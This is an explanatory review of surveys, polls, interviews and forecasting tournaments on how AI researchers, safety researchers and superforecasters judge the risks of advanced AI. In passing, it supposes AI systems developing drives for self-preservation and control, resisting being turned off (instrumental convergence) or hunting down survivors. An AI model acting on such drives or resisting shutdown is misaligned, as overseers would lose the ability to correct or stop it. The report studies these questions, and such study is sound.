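When a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the higher probabilities that AI Impacts collected, because people can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else. In other surveys, most researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and language researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' opinions about scaling. The newest poll, from October 2026, had only 103 respondents, about 55% of whom wanted to slow or temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI.

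### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, UCL invited 99,516 people to take its survey. It picked them at random from people with AI papers on a large preprint server. The first report on the results, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), covered 4,260 responses. The sample was broader than ESPAI's, since it included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

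One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into 51 categories, with some answers in two or three. The table shows the four most common worries and several relevant to AI safety.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
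| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| AI being unsafe in some unspecified way | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but the last five rows cover closely related fears and add up to 12%. That is a generous upper limit on the share of people whose main worry was losing control of AI, because some answers count more than once and others may be about faults in existing systems.

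Fear of a deliberate catastrophe would probably be classed under malicious use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists question in private say a killer pathogen is the risk that worries them most. A researcher who wrote this on UCL's form might not have been counted under existential risk, even if they were imagining an enormous number of deaths.

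About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although UCL left them to define the term themselves. Around 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2% of those who agreed).

Believers in AGI were also much more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, about four in ten opposed this and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). A sample with more believers in AGI could therefore show both more fear of extinction and more support for rapid development.

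The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. UCL reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the form. The 4,260 people in the final dataset are 4.3% of those invited, and UCL offered no payment. AI Impacts also objects that UCL excluded 20% of the completed forms. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed forms from people who had ticked a consent box, but this doesn't make clear why 1,058 of the 5,318 completed forms are missing.

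However, non-response bias is unlikely to overturn the main result. If people whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely as others to respond, their true share would still be only about 7%.

### Rating a risk and naming it first

ESPAI's 2024 median of 10% is a probability of extinction, while UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but is almost certain that AI will spread false information may well name misinformation as their main worry. If every researcher thought and answered this way, ESPAI's median would be 10% and nobody in UCL's survey would name existential risk.

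Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". That is too strong, because UCL's open question asked respondents only for their biggest worry. Those who named something else may also be concerned about an existential threat.

Open questions also favour whatever comes to mind first, such as a problem in the news or at work. A direct question about extinction presents the idea to people who may never have considered it, and they can give a number without having much of an opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI partly for this reason, arguing that asking researchers for predictions hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

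In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly says he doesn't think most respondents to such surveys perform a careful risk analysis. The 2023 ESPAI supports this view to some extent, since some respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines still gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment.

A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction far ahead of deepfakes. Longtermists reason roughly this way. Most machine learning researchers either don't rank their worries like this or don't have much confidence in their 5% estimate. They may worry more about harms that are likely, close at hand or within their power to prevent. The surveys don't show which of these explanations is right.

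Like ESPAI's respondents, researchers in other surveys often combined concern with optimism. In UCL's survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists. About 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive.

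### Will scaling produce AGI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the 475 responses came from academics and a fifth from people in corporate research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

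The 76% may represent fewer people than the size of the survey suggests. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% chose reasoning. If a similar share answered the questions about AGI, the 76% represents about 200 people.

Someone who doubts that scaling is enough could still expect AGI before long, since researchers may soon find new methods. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. For example, training models to reason at length before they answer could count as a new method or as an extension of current ones.

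In a separate question, 77% of AAAI's respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Many of the 77% could also want to build AGI eventually, and their answer is weak evidence of how many of them fear a catastrophe.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, were sceptical about scaling even before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022. It analyses responses from 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

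Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. People could reject this very strong claim and still think that scaling was useful, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI.

### Mistaken beliefs about colleagues

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many people in their field would agree with each statement. AE Studio later asked effective altruists and alignment researchers to make similar predictions.

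| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

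The first row has the largest error in the survey, and the safest reading is that researchers did not know how unpopular the strong claim about scaling was. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. Random guesses would average 50%, close to the 47% in the table, and the actual predictions varied widely, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that most researchers thought the claim was popular.

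Respondents were more clearly wrong about how many of their colleagues would want NLP to draw more on related disciplines. Only 11% correctly predicted that at least 80% would, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

One possible explanation is that some opinions get more publicity than others. Large models dominated discussion of NLP in 2022, much as AI risk dominated discussion in effective altruism when AE Studio ran its survey. A researcher who claims that nobody in the field worries about extinction, or that everyone does, could easily be misjudging their colleagues' views for the same reason.

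In the NLP survey, about 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most (87%) expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, and 23% agreed with both statements. "Plausibly" doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so the 36% can't be converted into an estimate of P(doom). Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war.

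These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the sample was not very representative even then. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main association. More than a third of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter.

### A small poll from October 2026

ESPAI's latest results and the UCL analysis both came out in 2026 but rely on answers from 2024. The news site Cybernews ran an online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the 103 respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. About 39% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, 15.7% to halt it temporarily and 25.5% to keep the current pace.

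In total, 55% supported either slowing down or halting. Even if Cybernews's sample were random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be between 45% and 65%. The sample may be far from random, and neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* explains how Cybernews recruited people or how many declined.

The timing of the Cybernews poll could also have raised support for a slowdown. Alliancy notes that Cybernews ran it when tensions over AI safety were high, after a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the end of humanity. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the question was which pace would make them most optimistic. The Cybernews result is consistent with a shift towards caution since 2024, but the two polls are too different to establish one.

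The poll is more useful for comparing answers from the same people. More than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, but when Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Human misuse came first with 37.9%, followed by structural effects, such as the concentration of power, with 28.2%. So at least a fifth of respondents gave a catastrophe a 10% chance or more but did not choose misalignment as the greatest risk. Some may have had in mind a catastrophe caused by misuse, or one more than ten years away.

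Some respondents also combined doubts about current methods with short timelines for AGI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66% of respondents, but 52.4% said reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have given both kinds of answer, and some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

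### What a count of signatures shows

Surveys of published authors reach relatively few people at the companies that build the most advanced AI. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

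The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names from the day the letter was published. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had risen to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter.

These numbers don't show what share of employees support the letter. Anthropic's 533 signatures would be a majority if it had 1,000 employees, but about a tenth if it had 5,000. The numbers also don't show that support is stronger at Anthropic than at Google, because the companies differ in size and Google employs many people who don't work on AI. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as scientists, so dividing the total by the number of researchers would also be misleading.

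Even with the right headcount, the share of employees who signed would be only a rough lower limit on support. Employees who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, but they may also have missed it, disliked petitions or worried about their careers. If 100 out of 1,000 employees sign, support could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%. Unlike a survey, a petition doesn't let people record disagreement, so opponents look the same as people who never saw it.

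Signatures are stronger evidence of conviction when signing is risky. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed this letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. For many employees, signing meant agreeing with their bosses. But 267 people, or 24% of the first day's signatories, withheld their names, so some may have thought signing could hurt them.

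The letter shows that some insiders also want a way to slow AI down. But its supporters can't be compared directly with the 39% in the Cybernews poll, because someone who is happy with the current pace could still want the option of slowing down later. Finding out how many of the supporters' colleagues agree would require a poll of randomly chosen staff that let them answer "no".

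## Studies that put the same questions to safety researchers and other AI researchers

Only a few studies, all small, have put the same questions to different groups of AI researchers. The most direct comparison, from 2025, included at most ten safety researchers. The safety researchers rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated much more firmly than academics and industry professionals did, but most people in all three groups seem to have thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Respondents who knew less about safety research were somewhat less worried, though there is only weak evidence that they were less worried because they knew less. Interviews from the same year suggest that where people work also affects their views.

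### Why one questionnaire helps, and why the samples are small

When every group answers the same survey questions, a framing effect like the one in ESPAI can't create a false disagreement about timelines. If the groups also answer within the same few weeks, a new model or an alarming news story can't explain a gap between them either.

It is harder to recruit both groups in the same way. A survey organiser can find thousands of machine learning researchers through conference papers, but usually has to find safety researchers through their employers or training programmes. People who already know the organiser may also be more likely to reply than strangers.

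There are also few safety researchers to survey. If a survey went to all of the roughly 600 technical staff at known safety organisations and 10% replied, it would have 60 responses, and its percentages would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

### An early poll of four expert groups

The best-known early example is a poll from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent the same short form to four groups:

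- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- people who had attended two conferences on AGI, most of whom did technical work
- members of the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI

They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier milestone than ESPAI's HLMI. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that milestone, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be.

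| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of the milestone | Median chance of greatly surpassing humans within 30 more years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

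Different timelines don't explain why the groups gave catastrophe different probabilities. The philosophy group and the Greek association gave similar answers to both questions about timing, but the philosophy group's mean probability of a catastrophe was three times as high. The AGI group expected the fastest progress and gave catastrophe the highest probability, yet it also put the probability of an "extremely good" outcome at 28%, higher than the philosophy group (17%) or the most cited authors (20%). The AGI group's members were mostly trying to build general AI, so they don't represent safety researchers well.

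The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and were also the most willing to reply. These two groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, which raised the overall mean probability of a catastrophe to 18%. Weighting the four groups equally would lower it to 14%.

Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to answer, but only three did. They found no sign that these three expected the milestone later than the people who had already replied. Three people are far too few to support a conclusion, and the comparison covered only dates, so it can't show whether people who ignored the poll were less afraid of a catastrophe.

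### Who answered the 2025 survey

Severin Field ran the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* during a research fellowship at ERA, a programme in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). He also contacted around 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers came from his fellowship programme.

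About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% did something else. The paper gives the number of safety researchers as ten, but some of its results must come from fewer people. The paper reports that they split 25% to 75% on when to build AGI, which is possible with eight people but not with ten. Their average ratings of the survey's main statements are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven people answered those questions. In a group of seven, each person accounts for about 14 percentage points.

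In 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed AI experts about arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the experts' objections to these arguments from 42 transcripts and turned the most common ones into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

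### Where safety researchers differed from everyone else

The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
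| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
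| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The widest gaps are on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap, even with so few safety researchers. On the first question, safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, assuming that ratings vary as much within each group as in the whole sample. But this calculation treats the seven safety researchers as a random sample, which they are not, because they all came from a single fellowship.

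These safety researchers and their colleagues disagreed much less about whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control than about whether people could stop it. The difference on drives, about 0.4 points, could easily be due to chance. Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers to most of the statements.

The high agreement with the last statement (77%, or 78% in the paper's abstract) shows that most respondents accepted some responsibility for the problem, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Since 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered each. The two views are compatible, because an engineer can think that predictions of extinction are exaggerated and still believe that anyone who builds powerful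 systems should consider how they might fail.

The groups also had similar opinions about safety work. People in industry rejected the claim that such work is a waste of time at least as firmly as the safety researchers did.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also describes support for the possible moral status of AI as similar across groups, but the safety researchers' average rating was one point higher than the academics'.

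When Field asked when humanity should build AGI, 23% of all respondents said as fast as possible, 28% said soon but not as fast as possible, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Three quarters of the safety researchers said eventually but not soon, and none said never. People in industry were the most eager, with 36% wanting AGI as fast as possible.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

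Field grouped beliefs that tended to go together into two worldviews. In the first, *AI as a controllable tool*, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, *AI as an uncontrollable agent*, advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who wanted AGI sooner leaned towards the tool view, while safety researchers and people who knew the safety literature leaned towards the agent view.

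For example, respondents who wanted AGI "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted humanity never to build AGI gave it an average of 1.8, though that figure comes from only about six people.

The two worldviews are a useful shorthand, but experts don't necessarily fall into two camps. The correlations between beliefs would look much the same if opinions lay on a continuous scale with most people near the middle. Many of the correlations are also modest. For example, the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

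The wording of the questions also explains some of the clustering. Anyone who thinks future AIs will have no goals or drives should, to be consistent, deny that they will develop a drive for self-preservation. A correlation between those two answers therefore shows only that people understood the questions, which isn't evidence that they hold a broader philosophy of AI. To show that there are two camps, Field would need to find that few people hold mixed or intermediate views.

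### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system that manages a factory and one that searches for new medicines both have a reason to avoid being turned off, because neither can finish its task once it is off. More money and computing power would also help both. The idea matters to safety researchers because it means that an AI could resist human control even if no one gave it a hostile goal.

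In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% of respondents said they knew this concept well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly describes them as the share who had "heard of" it. In fact, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little. Respondents knew other safety concepts to very different degrees:

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Never heard or only heard of it |
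|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

Field found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Some of his figures look persuasive. For example, 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought people can always turn off AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

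However, the safety researchers may account for much of this difference. If about 20 people knew the term "scalable oversight", the 15% who agreed were three people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their average rating was 1.29. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the share from 3 in 20 to 3 in 13, or 23%. The gap between 23% and 41% could easily be chance in a sample this small.

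The correlations are also weak. The strongest, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people can always turn off AI, was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for at most 9% of the variation in any of the five beliefs Field tested. The paper marks some correlations below 0.2 as statistically significant, which seems inconsistent with its appendix, where a correlation of 0.22 is barely significant (p = 0.047).

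Familiarity with AI safety concepts was almost uncorrelated with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09 for instrumental convergence, 0.06 for scalable oversight and −0.06 for the alignment problem). If people were unconcerned mainly because they didn't know the literature, those who knew it should have agreed much more often.

Many respondents had apparently reached a conclusion similar to instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, but 51% thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI.

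Correlations alone don't establish this conclusion or the opposite one, that people worry about AGI because they don't know enough machine learning. A sceptic could argue for the second by noting that respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised machine learning concept, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (r = 0.28). Knowing more about instrumental convergence had a weaker correlation with that statement, in the other direction (r = −0.14).

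Each side seems inclined to blame the other's ignorance. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". The respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but most still thought that better knowledge of AI would remove many of the fears.

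### Does reading the arguments change people's minds?

Field also ran an experiment that better tests the unfamiliarity explanation. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

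Concern rose slightly on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Russell's text was the best received. Field concluded that people's views are robust and that people may resist changing them.

This counts against the idea that brief exposure to the arguments is enough, but it isn't strong evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation. The readings took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn a research field. In addition, 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing the final ratings of any two would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on the five-point scale.

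In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. This suggests that many of them disagreed with safety researchers about priorities and timing, and that explaining the argument again would not resolve the disagreement.

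### What ESPAI shows about thought and experience

The 2023 ESPAI had a far larger sample. Respondents' median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

This fits Field's suggestion, but Grace and colleagues point out that although thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, people may also think about it because they are concerned. Their survey measured thought and concern at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

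The same paper also reports a much larger gap that is probably wrong: 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. These figures imply about 1,000 such answers from the two groups, which is almost the total for the whole survey and would leave almost none from the roughly 970 other respondents. A separate breakdown of the same question also gives both groups a median of 5%. The comparison of 9% with 5% is therefore safer to use.

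Other differences between machine learning researchers were mostly small. Academics and people in industry both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, as did researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Europe or North America. The median for those educated in Asia was 10%. About 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations. Researchers with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, with 48% giving such outcomes at least a 5% chance.

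### Interviews about automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Everyone answered questions from the same list but had room to explain their reasoning, and the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

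Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

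In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. At least 11 people must therefore have both named the risk and expressed such doubts. They may have thought that even a modest chance of an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, or that AI research could become dangerously fast without one.

The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't apply to AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of them because they had written about self-improving AI or joined related workshops. They found 10 of the 25 through referrals and contacts from MATS, the programme that trains safety researchers. Even if all 10 named the risk, so did 10 of the other 15. But the interviews were about automation from the start, and spending an hour discussing it may have made it seem more urgent than other dangers.

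Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student, for example, doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

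The interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI, and one said predictions of slow progress had often turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that people who raise the subject in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others suspected that strong believers leave universities for the companies, or that companies exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

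Field and colleagues do not identify which interviewees were safety researchers, so readers can't compare that group's views with those of the other interviewees. The interviews do show that AI researchers with similar technical training can hold different expectations depending on where they work. Participants also said their colleagues tended to share their views.

### Three explanations and how to test them

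The evidence fits at least three explanations of why people who know the safety literature are more worried. Field suggests that learning the arguments makes people worry. Worry could also come first, for example when a new model alarms a researcher, who then looks up the literature. Or people could get both the knowledge and the worry from those around them. A doctoral student who joins a group that discusses AI risk over lunch will pick up its vocabulary and perhaps its fears, without being persuaded by the arguments. Most of the safety researchers in the 2025 survey came through one fellowship, where they could have absorbed the knowledge and the worry together.

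A long course would test the first explanation better than a five-minute reading. Organisers could recruit machine learning researchers without mentioning risk, then randomly assign half of them to several weeks of reading on AI safety, including its best critics, and the other half to an equally long course on another AI topic. They would test whether participants understood the material as well as whether they recognised the terms, and ask how concerned they were before the course, just after it and a year later. If unfamiliarity explains much of the low concern, the safety course should raise it. If people learn the material and their concern barely changes, the other two explanations become more plausible.

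Such a study needs far more people than Field had. It would need roughly 175 people in each half to reliably detect a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on his scale. At his response rate of 10%, the organisers would have to invite about 3,500 researchers, and more if some dropped out.

To learn whether people worry about AI before they read about its risks or pick up the worry from colleagues, researchers would need to follow them over time. They could survey new doctoral students every six months about their concern, their reading and their closest colleagues' opinions. If worry leads people to the literature, concern should rise before they start reading. If colleagues matter more, students who join worried research groups should become more worried than students with the same initial views who join other groups. Students choose their groups partly because they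 already agree with them, so the best evidence would come from departments that assign new students to groups or offices at random.

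## Forecasting panels and structured debates between concerned and sceptical experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice had people who disagree about the danger from AI debate it for weeks or months, and neither side changed the other's views much. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that followed, but participants' overall accuracy so far is unrelated to how likely they think extinction is. FRI's newer panel forecasts when AGI will arrive, but its published comparisons don't separate safety researchers from other experts.

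### What these projects add to a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks participants to write down their reasons, read other people's and revise their forecasts. This gives them much longer to consider the probability of extinction than survey respondents, who may spend a minute on it and don't have to defend their answer. Participants also forecast events a few years away, so FRI can later check how accurate those who fear AI most, or least, were about these events.

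Ordinary prizes for accuracy don't work for forecasts about 2100, because the organisers would have to wait most of a century to award them. FRI used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and were scored on how close those predictions were. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts decades ahead, and the method can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

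### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in fields related to existential risk. (Hadshar reverses these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts with a team, and each team summarised its members' arguments. The table shows the median forecasts about AI.

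| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

FRI counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, but not an outcome in which billions of people survive but have no control over their future. ESPAI's main question includes that kind of disempowerment, so its respondents had a reason to give higher probabilities.

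Both groups thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than extinction. The ratio of the medians suggests that AI experts expected about a quarter of such catastrophes to kill everyone, and superforecasters about a sixth. The teams' arguments help explain this. Those who doubted extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. Others answered that a hostile system could try many methods, from engineered diseases to nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

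Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something that transforms the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. Without it, the same people had earlier given medians of 2% and 0.225% for extinction caused by AI.

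FRI also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%). When FRI asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers, they put nuclear weapons first. They may have thought AI was the smaller but more neglected problem.

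### Ties to effective altruism, and other doubts about the sample

About 42% of the tournament's experts (roughly 34 people) and 9% of its superforecasters (roughly 8) had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament report, as quoted in a reader comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts' greater concern may therefore come partly from contact with the movement rather than from knowledge of the technology. But attending one meetup doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and the 42% covers experts on every subject, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be different.

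These AI experts also aren't a sample of either safety researchers or machine learning researchers. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. An applicant could presumably qualify by having spent years on the theory of AI risk or by having published on computer vision.

Another commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Superforecasters are used to long tournaments, but an expert who is willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is rather unusual. The commenter suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. FRI could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire like the one AE Studio used.

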